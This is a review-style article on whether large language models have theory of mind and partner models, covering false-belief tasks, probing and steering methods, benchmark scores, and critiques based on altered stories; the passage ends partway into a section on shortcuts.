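# Theory of mind and partner models in large language models

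## What a partner model is and what would count as evidence for one

A partner model is the information a system holds about the particular agent it is dealing with and uses to predict or adapt to that agent. People form such models constantly, as when a teacher keeps track of what one pupil has misunderstood or a poker player remembers which opponent bluffs. Since the early 2020s, researchers have argued over whether large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also form partner models. They disagree partly because they have tested different abilities under the same name.

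Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to bake a white loaf, and it correctly answers that the loaf needs about forty minutes at 200 °C. The user's oven dial is in Fahrenheit, but the user overlooks the C, sets the dial to 200, and writes back an hour later that the loaf is pale and wet inside.

A system replying to this user might do any of four things. It might hold the information that the user believes 200 is the right number on a Fahrenheit dial. It might have inferred from spelling and phrasing what sort of person is writing, such as an American who is new to baking. It might have predicted the complaint. And it might produce a reply that fits this user, pointing out the mix-up instead of recommending another ten minutes of baking.

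One of these can easily occur without the others. Complaints about pale loaves are common enough that a model could predict the message without information about its cause. It could classify the user as American and never connect that with the oven. It could even correctly answer a direct question about what the user believes and still recommend ten more minutes of baking in its reply to the user.

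### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Psychologists study the belief part of this as theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict behaviour. This overlaps with having a partner model, but a partner model also covers facts that are not mental states, such as the baker being American. Theory of mind also doesn't require a partner, since a reader can work out what a character in a novel believes.

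The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this did not settle the question, because an animal that has often climbed and reached for things might recognise an unfinished sequence and pick the picture that completes it, without attributing any wish or knowledge to the man. The same alternative explanation, association rather than inference, has come up again in the debate over language models.

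Researchers studying this question in children wanted a test that a child could not pass just by knowing the facts. In the standard version, as Bloom and German (2000) describe it, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A false-belief task is a test like this one, in which the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief. The belief must be false because, if Anne had left the chocolate in the basket, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally. Younger children give the chocolate's actual location and point to the box. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the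 preschool years.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, use a story about a brother and sister. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ayla moves it to the toy box. "Where will Murat look?" is a first-order question because it concerns one person's belief about the world. In the second-order version, Murat sees the move through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?" concerns her belief about his belief, and the correct answer is the drawer. Children begin to pass first-order tasks at around four and second-order tasks one to three years later.

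Their study also shows how a well-designed story makes wrong answers informative. In the plain version, a child who answers "the toy box" could be reporting where the chocolate is or where Murat thinks it is. So Arslan and colleagues had the mother in the story move the chocolate once more, to the TV stand, while both of her children were out, which gave each depth of reasoning a different answer. Of 72 five- and six-year-olds, only 17% answered correctly, and 65% of the wrong answers were the first-order one, where Murat thinks the chocolate is.

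Studies number the orders of theory of mind differently. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) counts the test subject's own mental state as the first order, so its second order is what most other studies call the first. The wording of a question can also make it seem deeper than it is. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four stood together and watched the cake's last move, that event determines the answer at every layer, and a respondent can ignore the nesting. They therefore define an *effective order*. For each successive layer (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on), they find the latest event that fixes the answer, and count the distinct events. In one benchmark, only 3 of 120 fourth-order questions had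 an effective order of four.

### How developers make a chat model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal weights. This process doesn't explicitly require a model of anyone's mind, but it may reward one, because the next line of a story or a quarrel often depends on what somebody knows or wants. It may equally reward imitation. Ackerman (2026) observes in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* that people's reasoning about each other is so common in the training data that a model may have learned to mimic it without learning a causal model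 that it can use in arbitrary settings.

A pretrained network continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers first train it on supervised examples, which pair an instruction with a good response. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses that are then scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can come from human raters' preferences. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the scores often come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

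The network processes a conversation as one long string of tokens. The chat template divides this string into turns, using special tokens to mark which parts belong to the user and which to the assistant. In normal use, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, lets the network write, and stops it at the marker that ends the turn. By convention, the network reads the user's messages and doesn't write them, but if the transcript ends with the marker that opens a user's turn, the same network will write the user's next message.

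### Hidden states, probes and steering

Each token becomes a list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both animals and sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. Any information about our baker that influences the reply has to pass through them.

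A linear probe is a way to read information from a model's hidden states. To find out whether a model registers that a user is American, a researcher collects conversations for which the answer is known, runs them through the model, saves the hidden states at some layer, and fits a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of their values. If the classifier succeeds on conversations it has not seen, the hidden states contain the information in an accessible form. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe for the truth of statements that used the twelfth layer of the small model Llama-3-8B and reached 94% accuracy on test statements.

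Other decoders are more powerful. *CoSToM* (2026) passes the hidden states from a dialogue to a second copy of the same model, which then answers questions about the speakers' mental states. But a decoder that is itself a language model may work out some of the answers on its own. Even a plain probe shows only that an outside classifier can extract the information, which the model itself may not use.

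Activation steering tests whether a model uses a representation. The researcher changes the hidden states along a chosen direction and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) give a clear example in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, using the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They computed the average difference between hidden states from stories in which a character's belief is false and those from stories in which it is true. On a false-belief story, certain late attention heads normally attend to the place in the text that names the object's old location. When the researchers subtracted the difference from the hidden states, those heads attended mostly to the current location. Adding it to true-belief stories had the reverse effect. A good steering experiment also needs a control, because any large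 enough change will disturb a network. In a companion test on individual heads, the researchers compared their change with one of the same size in a random direction.

### Three grades of evidence

The methods provide three grades of evidence for a partner model. The weakest, which is also the most common and the easiest to collect, is correct answers to questions about what a character such as Sally or the baker thinks. Adaptive action is stronger evidence, because the model has to do something that suits this partner and would not suit another. Ackerman's test, for example, requires subjects to act strategically on what others know instead of describing it. The strongest evidence is an internal state that carries the information about the partner and changes the model's behaviour accordingly when an experimenter alters it.

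Reaching one of these does not guarantee reaching those below it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that psychologists seldom had to worry about this because we assume that a person who can predict what someone else will do will use the prediction when deciding how to act. We can't assume this of language models. Several open models they tested could predict an opponent who always played Rock in Rock, Paper, Scissors, yet still chose among the three moves about evenly. A reasoning-trained model showed the reverse, playing nearly perfectly while predicting its opponent's moves only 64% of the time.

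Adaptive action has its own weakness as evidence, because good general habits are easy to mistake for it. A chatbot that gives every user oven temperatures in both Fahrenheit and Celsius would have saved the loaf without adapting to anyone. To show adaptation, an experimenter has to vary the partner and keep the rest of the situation the same.

The truth probe shows that a readable internal state may have little effect on the output. Keller and Eisenmann note that a model may separate true statements from false ones in its middle layers and still produce a false one at the end. A state that passes the steering test is stronger evidence, but it may be inaccurate, or too weak to decide the reply when other factors favour a different one. Good behaviour does not establish that a model has such a state either, because whatever causes the behaviour may represent the partner's belief or only a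 cue that usually accompanies it, such as the familiar plot of a Sally–Anne story, which appears many times in training data.

### A behaviour or a mechanism?

How much that last uncertainty matters depends on what "theory of mind" means, which researchers disagree about. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticizes the field for working almost entirely without a rigorous definition.

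Riemer and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour. In their view, if a system predicts and adapts well, it makes no practical difference whether it contains anything one could call a model of a mind. They argue that a predictor can reach the best possible accuracy by relying on a variable that is perfectly correlated with what the other agent is really considering. They add that in reinforcement learning, methods with and without an explicit model can express the same range of behaviour, so a definition that requires a model would not identify any extra ability. This second argument seems to me insufficient, because the fact that a model-free system *could* behave equally well does not show that training on a finite body of text will produce one that does.

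*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), from Julian Jara-Ettinger's group at Yale, defines having a theory of mind as having a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. This causal model need not resemble the human one, but it must be coherent, abstract and consistent. It is coherent if it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically, abstract if it carries over to situations that differ only on the surface, and consistent if the beliefs it infers from an action would lead it to predict that same action. The version of GPT-4o tested, from May 2024, met only the coherence requirement. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes *associative* theory of mind, which maps cues about mental states to behaviour, from *causal* theory of mind, which treats mental states as the cause of behaviour.

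The difference shows when a familiar correlation no longer holds. Suppose a second user reports the same pale loaf from Glasgow, with an oven that shows Celsius. A system that has only associated "200" and "pale" with a Fahrenheit mix-up will wrongly diagnose the same mix-up here. One that represents how the first user made the mistake has grounds to reject that diagnosis, since this oven has no Fahrenheit dial to misread, and to ask whether the oven was hot when the loaf went in. Premack and Woodruff similarly expected associations to serve in highly familiar situations and theories in novel ones. It is hard to know which situations are novel for a language model, because few outsiders can inspect the training data.

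It is hard to decide how much a model must do to meet the stricter definition. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating such capacities as all or nothing, since they vary by degree even among people. A mechanism can also be general without being specific to minds. The attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world, but also when a photograph has gone out of date and when a copied variable in a Python program keeps its old value. A steering direction taken from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from the belief stories themselves (by 23.2 against 20.9 logits, the raw scores behind a model's choice of token). In people, by contrast, one brain region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. None of this counts against the model on Riemer and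 colleagues' definition. It is harder to say whether it does on the Yale group's definition. The mechanism carries over between very different tasks, as they require, but detecting that a record is out of date is only part of explaining what someone will do because of it.

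## Tracking beliefs in stories: the tests and the scores

Most of the evidence about theory of mind in language models comes from tests in which a model reads a short story or conversation and answers questions about what the people in it know or believe. The characters are not the model's partners, but a chatbot helping the baker also has to distinguish what a person believes from what is true.

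### How a test item works

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) introduces its test with a simple story. Alice puts a ball in a box, and then Bob leaves. While he is away, Alice moves the ball to a basket.

A test designer works out the answers by noting who saw each event. Alice and Bob both saw the ball go into the box, but only Alice saw it go into the basket. Each character believes the ball is where they last saw it go. A nested belief, such as where Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is, depends on the last move that Bob knows Alice saw.

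| Question | Event that settles the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the ball now? | The move to the basket | Basket |
| Where was the ball at first? | The placing in the box | Box |
| Where will Alice look for it? | The move to the basket, which she made herself | Basket |
| Where will Bob look for it? | The placing in the box, the last move he saw | Box |
| Where does Bob think Alice will look? | The placing in the box, the last move he knows she saw | Box |
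| Where does Alice think Bob will look? | The placing in the box, the last move she knows he saw | Box |

The questions about where the ball is and where it was are controls. If a model gets them wrong, it has not followed the story, so its answer about Bob is little evidence of how it handles beliefs. A model could also get four of the six questions right by always naming the box. ToMi, a widely used benchmark from 2019, therefore offers a stricter score. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, describes this score, which counts a story as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. A model that always names the box would fail this story, and one that guesses between the two places at random would solve it one time in 64.

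Designers can also write a matching true-belief version, in which Bob stays and watches the ball go into the basket, so the right answer for Bob is the basket. A model that gives the old location whenever a story resembles the Sally and Anne story will fail this version.

Since the answers follow from who saw what, a program can generate any number of new stories with their answers. Getachew and Saparov (2025) built such a program, StorySim, in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* and used it to write comparable questions about beliefs and about the state of the world. Most of the models they tested answered the questions about the world more accurately. Without that comparison, low scores on the belief questions might have meant only that the stories were hard to follow.

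Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model may favour an option because of its position in the list, so careful studies repeat each question with the options in a different order. Open-ended answers need a judge, which is often another language model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama3-70b graded answers to open-ended questions about social situations and were the only two models to receive full marks. They may have deserved those marks, but a model that grades its own answers is likely to repeat any error it made in answering.

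### Deeper nesting, conversations and other mental states

Nesting the beliefs more deeply can make a test harder. Hi-ToM, a benchmark from 2023, has five questions per story, from the plain facts up to fourth-order beliefs. But a deeply nested question may need much less reasoning than its wording suggests, as the count of effective orders showed.

Another way is to replace the story with a conversation. Narrators often give the answer away with a sentence such as "Carlos did not see this", which people rarely say in real life. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, used a language model to write 256 conversations that characters leave and rejoin. In one of them, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. The test then asks what breed Kailey would think Linda's dog is. The right answer is that she doesn't know, because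 nobody has told her. The wrong answer, that she believes it is a golden retriever, is worded to share more words with the conversation, so a model that only matches words will choose it.

FANToM tests each such fact in six ways. The model says in its own words what Kailey believes, and also chooses between two statements of her belief. It lists everyone who could answer the question about the breed, and everyone who knows that the dog is a golden retriever. Then, for each character, it answers yes or no to whether they could answer the question and whether they know the breed. All six answers depend on who was present when Linda spoke, so a model that keeps track of this should get them all right.

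In 2023, when Kim and colleagues required correct answers across the question types, GPT-4 succeeded on only 26.6% of sets, even when it reasoned step by step. Graduate students succeeded on 87.5% of the 32 sets they tried, although they skipped the yes-or-no questions, which repeated the questions asking for a list of who knew something. In these lists, models more often included people who had been absent than left out people who had been present. After training on the test's format, a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, reached human scores on individual question types but got only 53.7% of the sets right.

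Other tests also cover emotions, desires, intentions and indirect speech. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 questions, written from scratch in Chinese and English, that cover eight kinds of task and 31 abilities. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. For one question, the model has to choose what Mike probably feels, which is pride. For the next, it is told that he feels guilty instead and has to choose why. The best of the explanations offered is that his brother works without a break to pay for the lessons.

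Twenty graduate students averaged 85.4% on the ToMBench tasks, and the best model, a version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3%. But GPT-4 did better than the students on the false-belief stories. Chen, Wu and colleagues think this is because such stories follow a rigid template and models had many examples to learn from.

### The first claims of success

Michal Kosinski started much of the debate in 2023 by suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone intending it. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2024 version of his study, in which he gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks, each with true-belief controls and reversed versions. The oldest models solved none, ChatGPT-3.5 solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. A research assistant who did not know the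 hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand, as Keller and Eisenmann note, so the models could not have memorized the exact items. They could still have learned the familiar plot, and critics soon found that small changes to such stories made models fail.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests, including irony, indirect requests and faux pas, which are remarks that offend by accident. According to Babarczy and colleagues, GPT-4 matched or beat people on many of these tests but was relatively weak on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B seemed to do better on faux pas, but follow-up tests suggested that it may simply have tended to say that characters did not know something, which is the right answer for a speaker who commits a faux pas.

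*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* appeared in a journal in January 2026 but belongs to the same period, since the best models it tested were GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM. On a new handwritten test, GPT-4 matched adults overall and exceeded them on sixth-order inferences, which count as fifth-order in most other studies.

### Which tests are nearly saturated

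A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on saturation. It turned 46 kinds of task, most of them from developmental psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Accuracy rose from 45–55% for the Llama-2 models to more than 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. Stronger models have come out during 2026, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

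Tong and colleagues separated the task types covered by earlier benchmarks from their new ones. On the older types, models averaged around 90–100% accuracy on most questions. That average includes the weak models of 2023, so these questions are now of little use for comparing good models. The new types were much harder, and average accuracy was below 60% on many questions.

Scores also varied by mental state. Models did best on emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. They did worst on what Tong and colleagues call percepts, where the model has to work out what someone else can see from a different position. The median there was about 20%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and a lower score suggests that models favour particular wrong answers, possibly those that describe the view from the wrong position. But these questions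 require spatial reasoning as well as perspective-taking, and a model may fail them because it cannot reconstruct the scene from a written description.

Poor spatial reasoning is a less obvious explanation for the results on the See-Know Task, which tests whether a model can judge what someone knows from what they have perceived. Children master this early, but GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on it, compared with 96% on a test of hidden emotions that children pass later. An older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, came close to reversing the human order of development. On six tasks, ordered from the earliest children master to the latest, it scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%.

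Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably simulate theory of mind from patterns in text instead of building it on perception, as children do. The reversed order fits this explanation, since people often write about hidden feelings but seldom state that someone who has looked in a box knows what is in it. The order is not strong proof, however, because the tasks also differ in wording and in how tempting the wrong options are, and either difference could change which tasks are harder.

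CogToM may have been slightly easier for GPT-5.1 than for other models, because GPT-5.1 generated most of the items from human-written examples, and the researchers revised or discarded items when its answer differed from that of the human annotators. The test may also understate what models can do when they write out their reasoning, since the instructions required them to give only the letter of an option. CogToM has no separate human score. Its human figure is the rate at which two annotators agreed, which reached 100% on the percept tasks but does not measure how well people would do on the finished test.

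Strange Stories, another classic test, also seems close to its limit. The psychologist Francesca Happé devised it in 1994 for people who pass simple false-belief tasks. Each story contains something like a white lie, a sarcastic remark or a double bluff, and the reader has to explain why the character said it. Babarczy and colleagues compared five models with people on an adapted version, varying the number of useful clues in each story and whether it included distracting information. The older and smaller models did much worse when clues were scarce, and distracting information also lowered their scores somewhat. GPT-4o, released in 2024, performed about as well as people even in the hardest condition.

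This is better evidence than a high score on the original stories because the variation shows what each model depends on. But it only covers explaining a character's words and actions, and a model that explains sarcasm well may not accurately track who was in the room.

More deeply nested beliefs are harder for models on some tests but not on others. In CogToM, accuracy was about 15% lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. In FANToM, most models did slightly better on second-order questions, with GPT-4 scoring 66.7% on these and 63.8% on first-order questions. A likely reason is that FANToM's second-order questions often depend on the same absence as the first-order ones. For example, what Kailey believes and what David thinks she believes both depend on her having been out of the room when the others discussed the dog.

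### The same beliefs in five languages

If a model works out beliefs from the events of a story, translating the story into another language the model understands should make little difference. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *XToM* with 15,115 questions in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. They took material from ToMi, FANToM and a set of negotiation dialogues, had GPT-4o translate it, and employed people to correct the translations. They also replaced names with labels such as "Person 1", since English names might have favoured English.

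Each FANToM conversation came with questions about facts and beliefs. All the models answered the factual questions well in every language, which means they could read the texts. Most did far worse on the belief questions, and their scores depended on the language. Llama-3.3-70B got 58.8% in English but 42.1% in Japanese. GPT-4o scored highest in Japanese and 11 points lower in Chinese.

DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was the exception to the generally low scores. It scored 84.3% in Chinese and also did well in German, French and Japanese, but dropped to 75.5% in English. These results show that the poor scores of 2023 no longer describe what models can do with such conversations. However, they are for single questions, so R1 may still fall short of people on FANToM's much stricter all-or-nothing sets.

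Chan and colleagues also checked whether a model gave the same answer in all five languages. Larger models were more consistent about facts but not necessarily about beliefs. Chan and colleagues take this to mean that the models lack a general ability to reason about minds. That seems right for the models whose scores were low everywhere, but less so for R1. People who have theory of mind can also do worse in one language than another, and some of the conversations concern customs, such as festivals, that translate poorly.

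### Asking for the beliefs themselves

A model can answer one question about Bob correctly and still get his other beliefs wrong. It may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also write that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, which cannot be right because Bob knows nothing about the basket. Bawatneh and colleagues designed OmniToM to reveal such errors by having models write out what every character believes.

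They used 895 stories from ToMBench. For each one, the model lists the plain facts, then the beliefs of each character about the world, and then beliefs about other characters' beliefs. GPT-5 compares this list with a reference list and judges which statements match. The score combines precision *P*, the share of the model's statements that match something in the reference, with recall *R*, the share of the reference that the model recovered:

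F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In one example, Xiao Hong wants the bigger office of a colleague, Xiao Li. A model writes six statements, all of which match the reference. The reference also has six statements, and the model misses one of them, that the two are colleagues. Precision is therefore 6/6, recall is 5/6, and F₁ is about 91%.

Actual scores were much lower. The best of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F₁ of 61.6%, although it answered 80.7% of the ordinary ToMBench questions about the same stories correctly. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because writing a complete list is a different task from choosing an option. Within the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.5% on plain facts but only 52.9% on first-order beliefs and 54.9% on deeper ones. Its score dropped when it had to assign a fact to a particular person, but did not drop further when another layer of belief was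 added.

Models also ranked differently on the two kinds of test. Gemma 3 27B was second best of the nine at writing out beliefs but the worst at answering questions. Bawatneh and colleagues found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing about an event.

In a further stage, models received the reference beliefs and labeled each one on seven dimensions, including whether it was true and how the character had acquired it. Most models scored above 90% at counting the layers of a nested belief. Models did worst at classifying knowledge as private, shared between characters or public, with scores from 56% to 75%. Most had particular trouble with shared knowledge.

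The low F₁ scores need some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its own F₁ against human annotations of 21 other stories was only 72.9%. A model could therefore lose points for disagreeing with Claude even where a person would have agreed with the model. The choice of judge matters even more. Scores rose by 14 to 19 points when Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-5 as the judge, although GPT-5 had agreed with human judges more often. A character's beliefs also have no natural limit, so two sensible readers might write different lists without either making a mistake. The absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how close models are to people. Cases in which a model credits an absent character with knowledge are better evidence, because they would be wrong under any reference list.

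### What someone used to believe

In most of these tests, the question is what a character believes at the end. In a real conversation, people change their minds, and what they thought before can still matter. For example, after the baker learns about the mix-up, a chatbot still needs to recall the baker's earlier belief to explain why the loaf was pale.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces DToM-Track, a test of whether models can track how beliefs change during a conversation. In one conversation, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, explains that it requires 24 hours' notice. The model being tested must say what Alex believed before Ben's explanation, what Alex believes now, and when the belief changed. The researchers generated the conversations by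 having a language model play both roles, and chose beforehand the turn at which each belief would change.

Six models answered 5,794 questions with four options each. On average, they identified the current belief 63.9% of the time and the point of change 67.5% of the time, but the earlier belief only 27.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 40.9% on earlier beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1%, about half the rate expected from guessing, possibly because it chose the current belief, which would be the most plausible wrong answer.

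Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency and interference in human memory, where new information makes older information harder to retrieve. But a language model still has the whole conversation in its input, so the earlier belief has not faded as a human memory might. The model must be failing to find or use the right part of the text, unless the questions are faulty. Faulty questions are a serious possibility, because language models wrote the conversations and checked the questions, and the study has no human baseline to show whether people can answer them. All six models were also small or old by 2026. The result is good evidence that a model can follow a change of belief and still misreport the earlier belief, but it does not show that the best current models have the same weakness.

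## Whether passing the tests shows belief tracking

A model could score well on these tests without tracking anyone's beliefs. If it was trained on enough Sally–Anne stories, it may have learned only that the character who left the room will look in the object's original location. Critics have therefore looked for stories in which that answer is wrong.

### Small changes to familiar stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, began with the stories from Kosinski's study. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label, but she can't see inside the bag and has never seen it before. GPT-3.5, then the best model in Kosinski's study, had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

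In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then changed the bag to transparent plastic. Sam has to look at the bag to read its label, so she sees the popcorn and has no reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" close to zero.

He made seven other changes, some to this story and some to another, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 got all seven wrong.

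| What Ullman changed | Wrong answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The old container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | The old container | 97% |
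| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The old container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The old container | 99% |

The answers also depended on details unrelated to the story. GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn when completing the sentence "She loves eating" after a remark that Sam is delighted with the transparent bag. Ullman had at first reported an error here too, but an accidental double space in the prompt had caused it.

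Ullman argues that a few such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine correctly multiplies a hundred pairs of small numbers but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should suspect that it has memorized answers and not learned to multiply. The argument is good as long as the altered question is no harder for someone who has the ability. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, concede that it sometimes is harder. When other researchers gave people altered stories of this kind, their scores dropped too, although they still did much better than the models.

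One difficulty is that a written story makes every detail seem important. A child watching puppets can ignore a label, but a reader assumes that the writer mentioned it for a reason. Hu and colleagues give the example of a hard drive whose label "confusingly" says that it contains video files when it contains audio. The word leads readers to expect a confused character, even though her boss then tells her to ignore the label.

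### Was the mistake about beliefs?

Another reply is that the models failed because they didn't understand transparent containers, not because they couldn't represent beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this with 14 stories about transparent containers, adding the missing steps to each story one at a time. They sampled each model's answer to each version 20 times.

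GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time on the unmodified stories. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she also recognized what was inside raised it to 90%. The extra length and the mention of a mental state did not fully explain this gain, since accuracy was 27% when the character recognized what the label said and 56% when she "visualized" the contents.

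Keller and Eisenmann attribute many of the errors to a limited model of the world, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. But the sentence that supplied the physical fact didn't help at all. GPT-4 mainly failed to infer that someone who looks at a visible thing knows what it is. This inference is part of theory of mind and is close to what the See-Know Task measures, on which GPT-5.1 did poorly. The most helpful sentence nearly reveals Sam's belief, so GPT-4's success with it is modest evidence of belief tracking.

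Pi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the sentences they added did not make the stories more like Kosinski's originals. But they think a model with a robust theory of mind would have made the missing inference without help.

### Do reasoning models resist the changes?

Models trained to reason before answering might supply such steps themselves. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. Ullman's stories had been public for years and could have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. In their version of his transparent-bag story, Jake finds a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" but full of toys. An answer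 earned full marks only if the explanation was also right.

The researchers report scores for seven of Ullman's eight changes, with two questions for each. On five of the changes, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it. The other three models scored between 85% and 90%.

In one of these stories, Jake puts the toys in the box and writes the false label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label "would override his memory". When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and earned half marks. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social reasoning. Comparing Claude's results with and without reasoning supports this, but the test has so few questions that it can give only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

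In the other two changes, Adu leaves a flower in a transparent bag or on top of a chest, and Lin moves it while Adu is out. Every model scored zero except GPT-5, which earned half marks on the transparent containers. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room.

The stories may be at fault, however. In them, Adu comes back, enters the room and doesn't know what happened while he was away. Unlike Ullman's story about the cat on the basket, they don't mention the character looking around. A careful reader could reasonably answer that Adu will first look where he left the flower. Scores from people would help settle this, but the study compares only models. Ullman's results were less open to this objection, since GPT-3.5 made the same error with transparent containers even when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room.

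Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on three existing benchmarks and found no general advantage for reasoning models. The reasoning models did better in every pairing on ToMBench. On ToMATO, which uses conversations between role-playing agents, they did worse in every pairing, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. On Hi-ToM, which tests deeply nested beliefs, OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4o by 14 points, but DeepSeek R1 scored about 14 points below DeepSeek V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

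Gong and colleagues also found that longer reasoning went with more errors. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest. They call this a collapse of slow thinking, but a simpler explanation may be that some responses reached the output limit before giving an answer. They limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 characters of English, and R1's errors on Hi-ToM peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The limit would also help to explain why the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

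The limit doesn't explain everything. On Hi-ToM, reasoning models did much better when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. The models' written reasoning suggested that they had been looking for the most plausible option instead of working out the answer.

### Shortcuts

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from people. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) suspected that language models were passing false-belief tests in a similar way. They expanded Ullman's examples into a 183-question test, adding stories in which the character's belief is true.

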